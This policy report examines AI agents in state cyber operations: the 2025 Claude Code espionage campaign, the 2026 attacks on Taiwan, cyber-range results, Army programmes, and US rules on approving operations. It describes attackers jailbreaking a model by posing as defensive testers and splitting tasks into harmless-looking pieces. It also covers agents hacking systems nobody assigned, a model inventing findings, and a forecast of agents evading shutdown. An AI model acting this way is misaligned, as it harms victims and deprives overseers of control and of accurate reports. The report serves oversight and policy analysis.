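# AI agents in state cyber operations: delegated authority, identity and trust, and accountability

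## State cyber operations and the AI agents now used in them

In a state cyber operation, a government works inside computer networks to defend its own systems, or to collect information from other people's systems or disable them. For decades human operators made nearly all the choices in this work, using software that followed fixed instructions. Since 2025 some states, and groups working for them, have handed parts of it to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, memory and a goal, and that chooses and carries out its own steps. Using agents in this work raises questions about who may deploy them, how anyone can check whom they act for, and who is accountable for what they do.

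### Three kinds of operation, and who runs them

Defence is the least contentious kind of state cyber operation. A state's own staff look for intruders in government networks, close weaknesses and take malicious software apart to see how it works. They have permission to be in these networks, so their mistakes mostly hurt the state itself.

In a cyber surveillance operation, a state secretly enters a computer system to collect information. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management as an example. Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and stole the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors.

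A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys a computer system, its data or what it controls. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel.

Surveillance and effects operations both begin when someone gets into a system without the owner's consent. An operator with enough access to copy a database can often delete it too, and a victim who finds the intruder may have no way to tell which the intruder intends. An AI agent sent to copy data often has the access to delete it as well, so it is limited to copying mostly by its instructions and permissions.

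Four kinds of organisation run these operations. Military commands use them to support armed forces. The head of U.S. Cyber Command, for example, has described its part in operations in South America, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. Intelligence services do most of the surveillance, and some also defend networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyber defence, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Police forces enter criminals' servers to gather evidence or take the servers offline, usually under a warrant. Contractors build tools and supply staff for the other three. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a US presidential memorandum of August 2026 that orders a programme in which private firms would themselves run surveillance and effects operations against foreign criminal groups.

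The categories are hard to separate in practice. The US National Security Agency, an intelligence service, shares a base and resources with Cyber Command. When investigators call a hacking group "state-sponsored", they often cannot tell whether its members are officers, contractors or criminals whom a government tolerates.

### How an AI agent works

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes most agents as working in a loop. A large language model writes a plan, then picks and uses a tool, such as a web browser, a database query or a program that runs code. It evaluates the result and chooses the next step. It can also store what it learns in memory and fetch more information from outside. An agent can take dozens of these steps in a row without human input.

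A ministry might need to find out which of its 2,000 computers run outdated software, which is a routine defensive job. A programmer could write a script, a fixed list of instructions, that queries each machine for its version number and records the reply. If a reply comes in an unexpected format, the script records an error and moves on, because the programmer planned nothing else. An AI agent is given the goal instead of the list. If it got the same reply, it might look up the manual and try a different query. If that failed too, it might find and read an inventory kept by another department, a step that nobody specified and perhaps nobody meant to allow.

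An official can approve a script by reading it, or by trusting someone who has, but approving an agent means approving a goal and some limits without a list of the actions it will take.

A *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. When an estate agent sells a house, for example, the seller is the principal. A *mandate* is the approved statement of an operation's targets, permitted effects, duration and conditions. A builder's work order is a mandate if it names the kitchen, allows the builder to remove one wall, sets Friday as the deadline and requires the water to be turned off first.

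*Authentication* means checking the identity of a person or system, as a cash machine does with a card and a PIN. *Authorisation* means deciding whether an authenticated party may take a particular action. After accepting the PIN, the cash machine will still refuse a withdrawal above the daily limit. People often confuse the two, which matters with agents because proof that an agent belongs to a certain agency doesn't show that the agency allowed it to switch anything off.

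### Agents in real operations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of AI agents used in a state cyber operation. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned victims.

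The operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also used the framework to split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and to pass these to separate copies of the model. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

People did the other 10 to 20 percent of the work. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking at a system to breaking into it, approved the use of stolen passwords to go further, and decided which data to take. In one worked example, the model spends one to four hours finding and preparing a way in, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. In another, the model spends two to six hours searching and sorting a database, and a person spends five to twenty minutes reviewing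 the result.

The widely cited percentage therefore measures labour, not authority, which stayed almost wholly with the operators. Just Security's contributors describe the campaign as "planned and executed primarily by an AI system", but "planned" seems too strong, given that a human typed in each target. Whether a person can properly judge four hours of machine work in two minutes is a separate and fair concern.

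The model was also unreliable. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results. These errors occurred in 2025, with the models available then. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only what passed through Claude, so its account leaves out whatever the group did by other means.

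On 13 August 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July, combining manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) also reports an account from Dream, an Israeli security company that said it had recovered the agents' entire workspace. Dream said that over four days a team of agents extracted scores of officials' passwords, stole personnel records from the justice ministry and scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) gives the figures as 85 accounts and 2,500 personnel records.

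Accounts differ on how much the agents did alone. A Taipei Times editorial (2026) counted 12 waves of attacks and called this probably the first disclosed case of a fully autonomous AI attack on a government. The ministry called the attack a hybrid. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by Blanchard and Satter, pointed out that somebody still had to choose the victim and set the objective. The ministry's account seems safer to rely on, because its investigators had access to the victims' systems, while Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Attribution is also weaker than in the 2025 case. The ministry did not name China, and the public evidence of Chinese involvement is largely that the operators' internal messages were in simplified Chinese.

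In 2025 the attackers depended on a company's service, so the company could watch them and then shut them out. But anyone can run open-source agent software on their own machines, so there may be no single supplier who can see the whole operation.

Other kinds of attackers have taken up the same tools. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost.

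Defenders now use agents and models for work such as sifting data, as Anthropic did when it relied heavily on Claude in its own investigation. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK centre, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon wrote after a summer in which models from four companies had reached real systems during security tests.

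These cases are a skewed sample, because the public learns mainly about operations that somebody caught. It knows much less about Western states' use of agents against foreign systems, and mostly at second hand. For example, Just Security mentions press reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency deploy its Mythos model for offensive operations.

### What the strongest models can do in a test

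Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone, fill some of the gap. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that runs these tests, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

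The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but the builders of Zero Energy knew of none in it.

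The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with no human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models ran with their cyber safeguards off, faced no security team defending the network, and had extra starting access because of a setup error.

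GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also warns that these results do not mean a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

The lack of safeguards in the test probably does little to weaken the result where states are concerned. Safeguards are there to stop ordinary customers, and a government may be able to get a model without them, by agreement with the supplier or by using one whose weights are public. The lack of defenders weakens the result more, because the networks that states most want to enter have people watching them, and an intruder in Zero Energy faced no penalty for being noticed. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge,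 since it started the models further into the network than the designers intended. The test is therefore strong evidence that current models can find their own way through a well-built network, but rather weak evidence that they can do it undetected.

### What the United States has said it will do

President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America, which the White House released on 6 March 2026, pledges that the government will adopt agentic AI (that is, AI agents) in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". The mention of disruption is notable because disruption is an effects operation. Just Security's contributors take the sentence as a sign of how far US policy has moved, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. Both can be right, since a pillar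 that mirrors earlier policy can still include a new pledge. But the strategy is only seven pages long, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), and a pledge in so short a document commits the government to little.

Budgets are better evidence of intent. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for a programme named "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026, its first dedicated request for AI, and for $138 million in fiscal 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) lists what the money is for:

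- on the intelligence side, faster processing of large datasets and tracking of adversaries;
- on the offensive side, choosing and studying targets, automated planning, and a shorter path from target to operation;
- on the defensive side, quicker analysis of malware and standard reporting;
- underneath all of these, shared foundations such as model training, AI assurance and "agentic AI frameworks".

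Most of this describes software that helps human operators analyse and plan. Agents appear by name only among the foundations. The sum is about two thirds of one percent of the nearly $20.5 billion that, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon plans to spend on cyberspace activities in the same year. The command expects its needs to fall to $124 million in fiscal 2028, then to $50 million and $47 million. That could mean a short period of initial development followed by maintenance, or that the spending will move into other budget lines.

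Cyber Command's AI work is constrained by fragmentation as well as money. In *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026), a command official said that AI projects were scattered all over the organisation, with everyone doing "their own 'home brew' thing". This fragmentation matters at least as much as the $138 million to anyone who wants to know which agents are running and who approved them.

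### The ransomware-server case

Real operations reach the public in fragments, so an invented one is useful for testing ideas. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the invented case, a state decides to act against a group that lives off it. The facts are these:

- The state sends 50 AI agents.
- They have 72 hours.
- Their targets are 40 servers that the group uses, in three foreign countries.
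- On each server they are to copy the data and then shut the server down.
- One of the 40 servers turns out also to hold a clinic's patient records. Nobody who approved the operation knew this.

This operation falls into both categories because the copying is surveillance and the shutdown is an effect. A military command, an intelligence service, a police force or a contractor could run it, and who must approve it depends on which one does. The four parts of the mandate are the targets (40 named servers), the permitted effects (copying and shutdown), the duration (72 hours) and any conditions the approving officials added.

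Fifty agents working for 72 hours make 3,600 agent-hours, more than any small team could follow step by step. But a person could easily check the most important actions in that time. If they spent five to twenty minutes on each of the 40 servers before its shutdown, as the operators in the 2025 campaign did before they took data, the reviews would take between 3 hours 20 minutes and 13 hours 20 minutes in total.

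Suppose an agent opens the server in question and finds names, birth dates and diagnoses among the group's files. If it copies everything, the state ends up holding the medical records of foreign patients. If it shuts the server down, the clinic may lose those records in the middle of somebody's treatment. If it leaves the server alone, the group keeps a working machine. This problem arises without any malfunction or deception. The state sent this agent, the server is on the list, and the mandate, read literally, permits both copying the files and shutting the server down. A script would have done both without recognizing the medical records. Because an agent can recognize them, its instructions, a technical limit or a person with the power to say no has to determine what it does next.

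## When a cyber agent counts as autonomous

The agent at the clinic's server is autonomous in some decisions and not in others. Humans chose the server and set the 72 hours, but the agent chose how to get in. Now that patient records have turned up, who decides whether to go ahead with the shutdown depends on the conditions officials wrote into the mandate, if they wrote any. People usually describe a whole system as autonomous or not, which is too coarse to capture these differences. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, an article on defensive software, cites a typical definition: "software which acts on its own without human intervention".

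It works better to ask about one decision at a time. Five matter in a cyber operation:

- the target: which systems the agent enters or changes;
- the method: how it gets in and moves around;
- the timing: when it acts;
- the effect: what it does to a system or its data;
- stopping: when the operation ends, and on whose judgement.

An agent makes a decision if it chooses among several options based on its own assessment of the situation, and no human has to approve the choice before it takes effect. Otherwise, a human makes the decision. An agent can therefore be autonomous in some decisions and not in others. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, for example, the model chose its methods but decided very little else.

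### Automation, speed and capability

Automated software carries out a choice somebody made earlier. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) similarly distinguishes automation, which executes actions that people approved in advance, from agentic systems, which weigh the context and choose among several permitted responses. A practical test is whether the person who set up the software could have predicted, by reading it, what it would do in the situation at hand. If a firewall blocks an address after five failed logins, its administrator made that decision when writing the rule.

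Some software falls in between. Suppose a detector has learned from past traffic what an attack looks like, and always responds by disconnecting the machine involved. Nobody can tell in advance when it will react, so the software determines the timing, although a person chose the response.

An agent's speed does not show how autonomous it is. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of that command, claimed an agent can finish in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. Eubank also said that humans were supervising all of the agents' work at the time. If both statements are right, the Army worked much faster while delegating few decisions.

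Capability is what a model could do if allowed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network unaided. It would be just as skilled in a product that asks permission before every command, but it would have less autonomy. People are tempted to hand over more decisions to more skilled models, which is probably why they confuse capability with autonomy.

Agents also sometimes make decisions that nobody delegated to them. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command ECHOTRIBBLE AI Agents* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, lists agents that broke into Australian government computers and the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack anything. After an incident, investigators therefore need to know both who was supposed to make each decision and who actually made it.

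### In, on and out of the loop

Officials mostly describe autonomy with three labels. A human is *in the loop* if the agent needs approval before it acts. A human is *on the loop* if the agent acts without waiting for approval while someone watches and can step in. A human is *out of the loop* if the agent acts and nobody can step in.

The labels work well for a single decision but mislead when someone applies one of them to a whole operation. In the ransomware case, an officer might approve every shutdown, watch the copying on a screen, and never look at the routes the agents take to the servers. That officer is in the loop for the shutdowns, on the loop for the copying, and out of the loop for the routes. A minister who hears that "a human is in the loop" might reasonably but wrongly assume that the officer approves the copying and the routes too.

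The labels also leave out how much the human understands. A person who approves a request after a glance is formally as much in the loop as one who studies it for hours.

### Hard cases

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Within a day the Morris worm had reached thousands of machines, roughly a tenth of all those online, including some at military sites and medical research centres. It was autonomous by the definition quoted above, since it acted without human intervention.

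But Morris had made all the worm's decisions in advance, some of them badly. The worm tried a fixed set of ways to break into machines, and when it found a copy of itself already running, it was supposed to install another anyway one time in seven. That ratio was far too high, so copies piled up until machines stopped working. Morris had also provided no good way to stop the worm, so it was out of control without being autonomous. That difference affects the remedy, because a careful reader of the worm's code could have found the mistake before release, whereas reading an AI agent's code would not show which server it will enter next.

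Even when a human names the target, an agent that picks its own route makes decisions that affect others, because the route runs through machines that other people own. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, raised this problem with The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny quotes him: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" In his example, an agent goes through an American water utility because an enemy has hidden equipment there, and takes the utility down on the way.

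For this reason, every system that the agent enters or changes counts as a target in the list above. An agent that can freely choose its route therefore also makes target decisions, even if its orders don't describe them that way. A state can avoid this by approving a list of permitted networks along with the final target. This makes the agent less useful, since it may find the best route only once it is inside.

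The third case is a defensive agent that is allowed to isolate part of its owner's network without asking. Although it has no foreign target and the owner consents to its presence, it could cut off a hospital ward from its test results. If people have fixed both the trigger and the response, this is automation. If the agent judges whether an attack is under way, it decides the timing. If it can also choose between isolating a segment, rerouting traffic and blocking outside addresses, it decides the effect as well. Such an agent can have more autonomy than one that spies abroad under close supervision, so autonomy is a poor guide to whether an operation is aggressive or lawful.

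### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for cyber work. It began with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the task force started with a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. These teams defend military networks.

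"Mapped out" could describe a diagram or a working unit. Eubank said the task force had built the roles, trained the agents, and had them run operations in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Human operators check and retrain the agents there, and over time have let some of them work in the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Eubank did not say how many of the roles have reached that network. The public evidence indicates that the team has been designed and tested, and that some agents are working on a live network.

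According to Ceder, soldiers watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board inside the command then decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. This is close to the decision-by-decision approach, since the board approves an agent for a specific task rather than declaring it trustworthy overall.

Eubank described all current work as "safeguarded human-in-the-loop", but according to the same account, the teams of agents check in with their human team daily. If that were the only control, the human would not be in the loop in the strict sense, because an agent would take many steps without waiting for anyone. By Eubank's figures, an agent can do about three months of an analyst's work in a day. The soldiers who watch the agents may well be approving individual steps too, but the label alone doesn't establish that.

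Eubank also said that no agent had "strayed" so far, and credited the command's tight framework. This is weak evidence about how agents will behave with more freedom, because it comes from the officer responsible for the programme and covers a period when agents had narrow roles. The plan is to give them more freedom, and Eubank spoke of working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", with guardrails that draw on what human operators have learned about defending and attacking networks.

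### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command is also seeking agents for attack, under the codename ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) cites a question-and-answer document, among others the command circulated to possible contractors, that describes the project as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents are to navigate networks on their own and "neutralize" targets, which can mean disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them.

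Some of the material was public already. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a requirement on an official event page that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", and slides from a meeting with vendors in June. Put together with the leaked documents, these give a fair picture of who would make each decision:

| Decision | Who would make it | Basis in the documents |
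|---|---|---|
| Target | A human at first, then partly the agent | Operators set "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack. In a slide example, the software finds further potential targets on the same network. |
| Method | The agent | It moves through networks by itself and must be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". |
| Timing | Shared | Operators set the conditions for action, and the agent judges when they hold. |
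| Effect | Unclear | "Neutralize" covers everything from a temporary shutdown to deletion, and no report settles who picks. |
| Stopping | Mostly the agent | It removes itself once its task is complete, and reports back as little as possible. |

The target row deserves the most attention. In the slide example, the software arrives on a laptop, finds an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC nearby, and makes a version of itself for each. Biddle compares the agents to a computer worm, and they do spread like one. But Morris's worm treated every machine it could reach alike, whereas these agents would have to judge which machines matter, and nobody could check those judgements beforehand by reading the program.

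The coverage of the agent's use on "air-gapped" systems, meaning computers with no connection to outside networks, is more frightening than the public requirements justify. Antipov (2026), in *Пентагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов*, an article on a Russian security news site, points out that under these requirements the agent only has to be able to work inside such a system once somebody has delivered it there, not cross the gap itself.

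ECHOTRIBBLE is also further from use than the term "autonomous weapons" suggests. The organisers received 65 white papers, heard five teams between 6 and 8 October 2026, and picked one company, which they have not named. *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026) still placed the project in its "whitepaper phase" eleven days later, which was slightly out of date. When Stanciuc wrote on 20 October, there was not yet a statement of work or a contract. In the June slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. If work begins only with a contract, a prototype before April 2027 seems unlikely. Antipov found no public evidence that the Army already uses such agents in real attacks.

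David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", given how current AI is known to fail. His view is unsurprising, since he founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, but the unauthorised break-ins of 2026 give it some support. The command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. Eubank's assurance about humans in the loop described work under way in October, so it can't be taken as a promise about ECHOTRIBBLE, whose written requirements suggest otherwise.

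### A forecast for operations without humans

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to estimate when AI could run an entire attack alone. It defined "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" as systems that can start and complete a sustained offensive operation without human supervision. Such agents would need the offensive skills to break into well-defended networks in several stages and stay there for weeks or longer. They would also need the operational skills to obtain computing power and money, coordinate many copies of themselves, and avoid shutdown. The institute set the minimum capability at that of ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million.

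This definition mainly describes capability. The institute measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a system can handle, so a government could own an agent that meets the definition and still have a person approve every target. In its forecast, the institute estimates the date by which a state could hand over all five decisions, but says much less about whether any state will.

The institute's estimate was 2028 to 2030. It is based on the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The institute set a goal of one month of expert work, about 192 hours, and used two trends: one for software engineering from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one for cyber tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute.

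| Trend | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | about 7 months | 4.9 | late 2028 |
| Cyber tasks | 1 hour 20 minutes, about mid-2025 | about 8 months | 7.2 | spring 2030 |

In the first row, 192 hours is about 29 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes about 4.9 doublings, or about 34 months at seven months per doubling.

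The institute called this a naive sketch, and the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the operation needs six months of expert work, the range becomes 2030 to early 2032. Requiring 80 percent reliability cuts the starting horizon for software from over six hours to 55 minutes, and the same calculation then gives mid-2030 instead of 2028. Easy retries favor an earlier date, because an attacker who can try a hundred times may not mind failing half of them.

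On the cyber trend, models should by December 2026 succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert about six hours. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy range on every attempt. Its run times can't be compared with this scale, which measures human time, but a human expert seems very unlikely to finish the same job within a working day. Offensive skill therefore seems well ahead of the slower trend, and 2030 looks too late for that half of the definition.

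Tests have barely covered the operational half of the definition. A day or two in a network without defenders shows little about whether an agent can find its own computing power or survive a long search by defenders. The institute expects the date to depend on the skill that develops most slowly. So although 2028 is now easier to defend than 2030, real doubt remains about the operational half.

### Does human judgement move to the design stage?

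Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that fast defence changes where human judgement takes place. A power grid, they suggest, may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a chain of failures, while approval takes minutes or longer. They call this a "governance latency gap". People therefore have to decide in advance which responses the system may choose and what should trigger them. Human authority then lies in the design, and after an accident there may be no operator who made a decision at the time.

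The argument is sound when its premise is true, but that is less often than the phrase "machine speed" implies. The institute's report gives an average of about 48 minutes for an intruder to get from the first machine to a second, and about three days from entry to the removal of data. AI will shorten those times, but many intrusions still leave minutes for a decision, and the defender's problem is then having nobody awake to make it. That is still a decent reason to let an agent disconnect a laptop at three in the morning, since a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo.

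Even in their grid example, Yazdinejad and colleagues leave some judgement to humans at the moment of action. Their defensive system may isolate part of a network or block suspicious traffic, but they write that in current practice it could not operate physical switches or change the logic of the relays that protect the grid without human authorisation. The decisions that move to the design stage are therefore quick and mostly reversible. The researchers also describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

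The argument is much weaker for attack, because the attacker usually chooses when to act. In the ransomware case, the state has ample time to review each shutdown. The ECHOTRIBBLE documents suggest a different reason for minimal oversight: contact with headquarters could expose the agent, and is impossible from a network with no outside connection. These constraints are real, but a state that can't communicate with its agent during an attack can still decide not to launch it, an option that a grid operator under attack doesn't have.

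Judgement also cannot move entirely to the designers. They can decide in advance what an agent should do if it finds medical records, but not whether the files on a particular server are medical records or whether a clinic still depends on them. If no human is available, the agent has to judge that itself. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, doubts that it can. In remarks to The Intercept that Bot Mutiny summarises, Marcellino said that current public models lack the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. The Zero Energy result doesn't resolve this doubt, because it measured skill at breaking into a network on which no patients depended.

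The officials in the ransomware case could require an agent in advance to stop and ask when it finds data belonging to a third party. They would need to foresee only that something like the clinic might turn up, not the clinic itself. But the rule works only if the agent recognises such data and somebody with the authority to answer is available.

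## Delegated authority: who may approve a state cyber operation

An agent that stops at the clinic's server to ask for instructions needs an answer from someone authorized to give one. The officer on the night shift may be competent and fully informed, but she can let the operation go ahead only if her superiors have delegated that power to her.

*Delegated authority* is power to act that a principal gives to another party within stated limits and can withdraw. For example, a bank may let its branch managers approve loans of up to £50,000. The bank is the principal, and it can lower the limit or withdraw the authority at any time.

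A manager's authority is not the same as her access to the bank's systems. If the software would accept a loan of £500,000, she is able to make that loan but not entitled to. Authority is also different from an order. If a regional director with no power over her limit phones and tells her to lend £200,000 to a friend of his, she has an order but no authority to carry it out. On most days she has authority to lend but no order to lend to a particular customer. Delegating authority does not remove responsibility. When a £40,000 loan goes bad, the bank takes the loss and its directors may have to explain themselves to a regulator, even though none of them saw the application.

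Cyber operators routinely have far more access than authority.

### From the president to the operator

The main US statute on military cyber operations is section 394 of title 10, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It requires the Secretary of Defense to prepare for such operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized to do so". It does not itself approve any operation or set a general rule for who must approve which. Its definition of clandestine operations covers those that "the President or the Secretary" has authorised, and another clause preserves the Secretary's existing power to authorise specific operations. Congress therefore left the president and the Secretary to decide between them who approves what.

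In 2018 Congress classified clandestine military cyber operations as a "traditional military activity". US law requires the president to sign a written finding before a covert action, such as a secret CIA operation to influence events abroad, but exempts traditional military activities. The Pentagon can therefore run a secret cyber operation without the president approving that specific operation.

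Under a 2022 law, if the president determines that a foreign power is carrying out an "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of cyberattacks against the government or critical infrastructure, the president may authorise the Secretary, acting through the head of Cyber Command, to respond in foreign networks. A 2023 law lets the Secretary conduct cyber operations against Mexican criminal groups that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the southern border. So the military had some authority to act against criminals before private companies became involved.

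Presidents have filled the gap in the statute with secret directives. Barack Obama's 2012 directive put proposed operations through a slow review by many agencies. In August 2018 Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The text is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Approval thus moved from single operations to whole classes of them. Press reports in 2022 described a review under Joe Biden that left most of the military's new freedom intact. The second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 while carrying out its cyber strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. Because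 the document is secret, the president could amend it without the public knowing.

Authority passes from the Secretary to the head of Cyber Command, then to a subordinate headquarters, a team and an operator. No level can pass on more than it received. If the US military ran the ransomware case, the Secretary might let the commander approve temporary disruption of criminal servers. The commander might then approve disrupting these 40 servers for 72 hours, and the team leader might choose the order. The agents would come last and could receive no more authority than the team leader had.

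The team leader can probably skip the clinic's server, because doing less than the mandate permits needs no new authority. But if the commander approved the operation on condition that it would affect only criminals' data, only the commander or someone above can lift that condition. Anyone in the chain can usually stop, but going further needs approval from whoever set the limit. An agent that is unsure should therefore stop by default, because a wrongful stop rarely exceeds anyone's authority.

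### The directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber capabilities

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is the US military's main policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The 2012 version exempted autonomous cyber systems, and the Pentagon kept the exemption when it rewrote the directive in January 2023.

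Under this directive, a drone that picks its own targets may need approval from several of the Pentagon's most senior officials, but an agent that picks its own target servers does not. This exemption covers the kind of software the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE. It made more sense in 2012, when autonomous cyber software mostly meant programs that followed fixed rules and did reversible damage.

Agents covered by the exemption are still subject to the law of armed conflict in war, and to the chain of approval just described. The Trump administration has also issued a general policy, and the White House's June fact sheet on it, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for national security AI that is "robust, steerable, controllable" and keeps lines of accountability clear. 3000.09 is more useful than these general aims because it names the officials who have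 to agree before a weapon goes ahead.

### The August 2026 memorandum

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that opens a separate route, outside the military, for approving cyber operations by private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows only vetted US companies to join the programme against foreign criminal groups, and requires them to work under federal control.

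The programme is part of the National Coordination Center, which an earlier executive order set up. Two executive directors run it, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The president delegates to them the power to approve operations by their own departments' personnel, once they have coordinated with each other. A company proposes an operation as a "package". The directors must review every package, and the company cannot act until they give it written approval and direction. It is unclear whether both directors have to agree, since officials can coordinate without agreeing.

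The directors may not approve an operation that leads to "Critical Outcomes". An action falls into this category if it is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum doesn't name anyone else who may approve such an operation within the programme, so the proposal would presumably have to go to the president or another agency with its own powers.

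The threshold is high enough that an operation could wipe the accounts of a thousand innocent businesses and still fall below it because it was unlikely to injure anyone. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* lists other harms that would fall below it, including the exposure of private data, damage to shared cloud services and serious economic loss. The directors can refuse a package for any of these reasons, but the memorandum does not require them to.

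Companies also have duties once an operation is under way:

- If a company discovers that its activity has exceeded what the directors approved, it must cease, limit what it keeps of any data it should not have, and notify the Center at once. The examples given are the unintentional targeting of a US person, a system in the United States, or a system under a US person's control.
- If a company comes to reasonably believe that an approved operation may result in Critical Outcomes, it must notify the Center at once. There is no express duty to cease.

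The memorandum also authorises the two departments to demand a bond of at least $1 million from a company. They do not have to demand one, although several summaries treat it as compulsory. The minimum might worry a small firm but hardly a large contractor. The company loses the bond if it breaks its contract, whether or not anyone suffered harm, and there is no provision for paying the money to a victim.

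The memorandum's public text does not mention AI. The closest clause directs the Center to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". The clause most naturally covers office work, such as sorting proposals and checking them against other agencies' plans. Automation cannot replace the directors' written approval, because it must comply with the rest of the memorandum, but it could weaken that approval in practice. If software fills in a standard template and recommends a decision, a director with fifty packages to review may sign without examining the targets. The public text also does not prohibit companies from using AI agents in the operations themselves.

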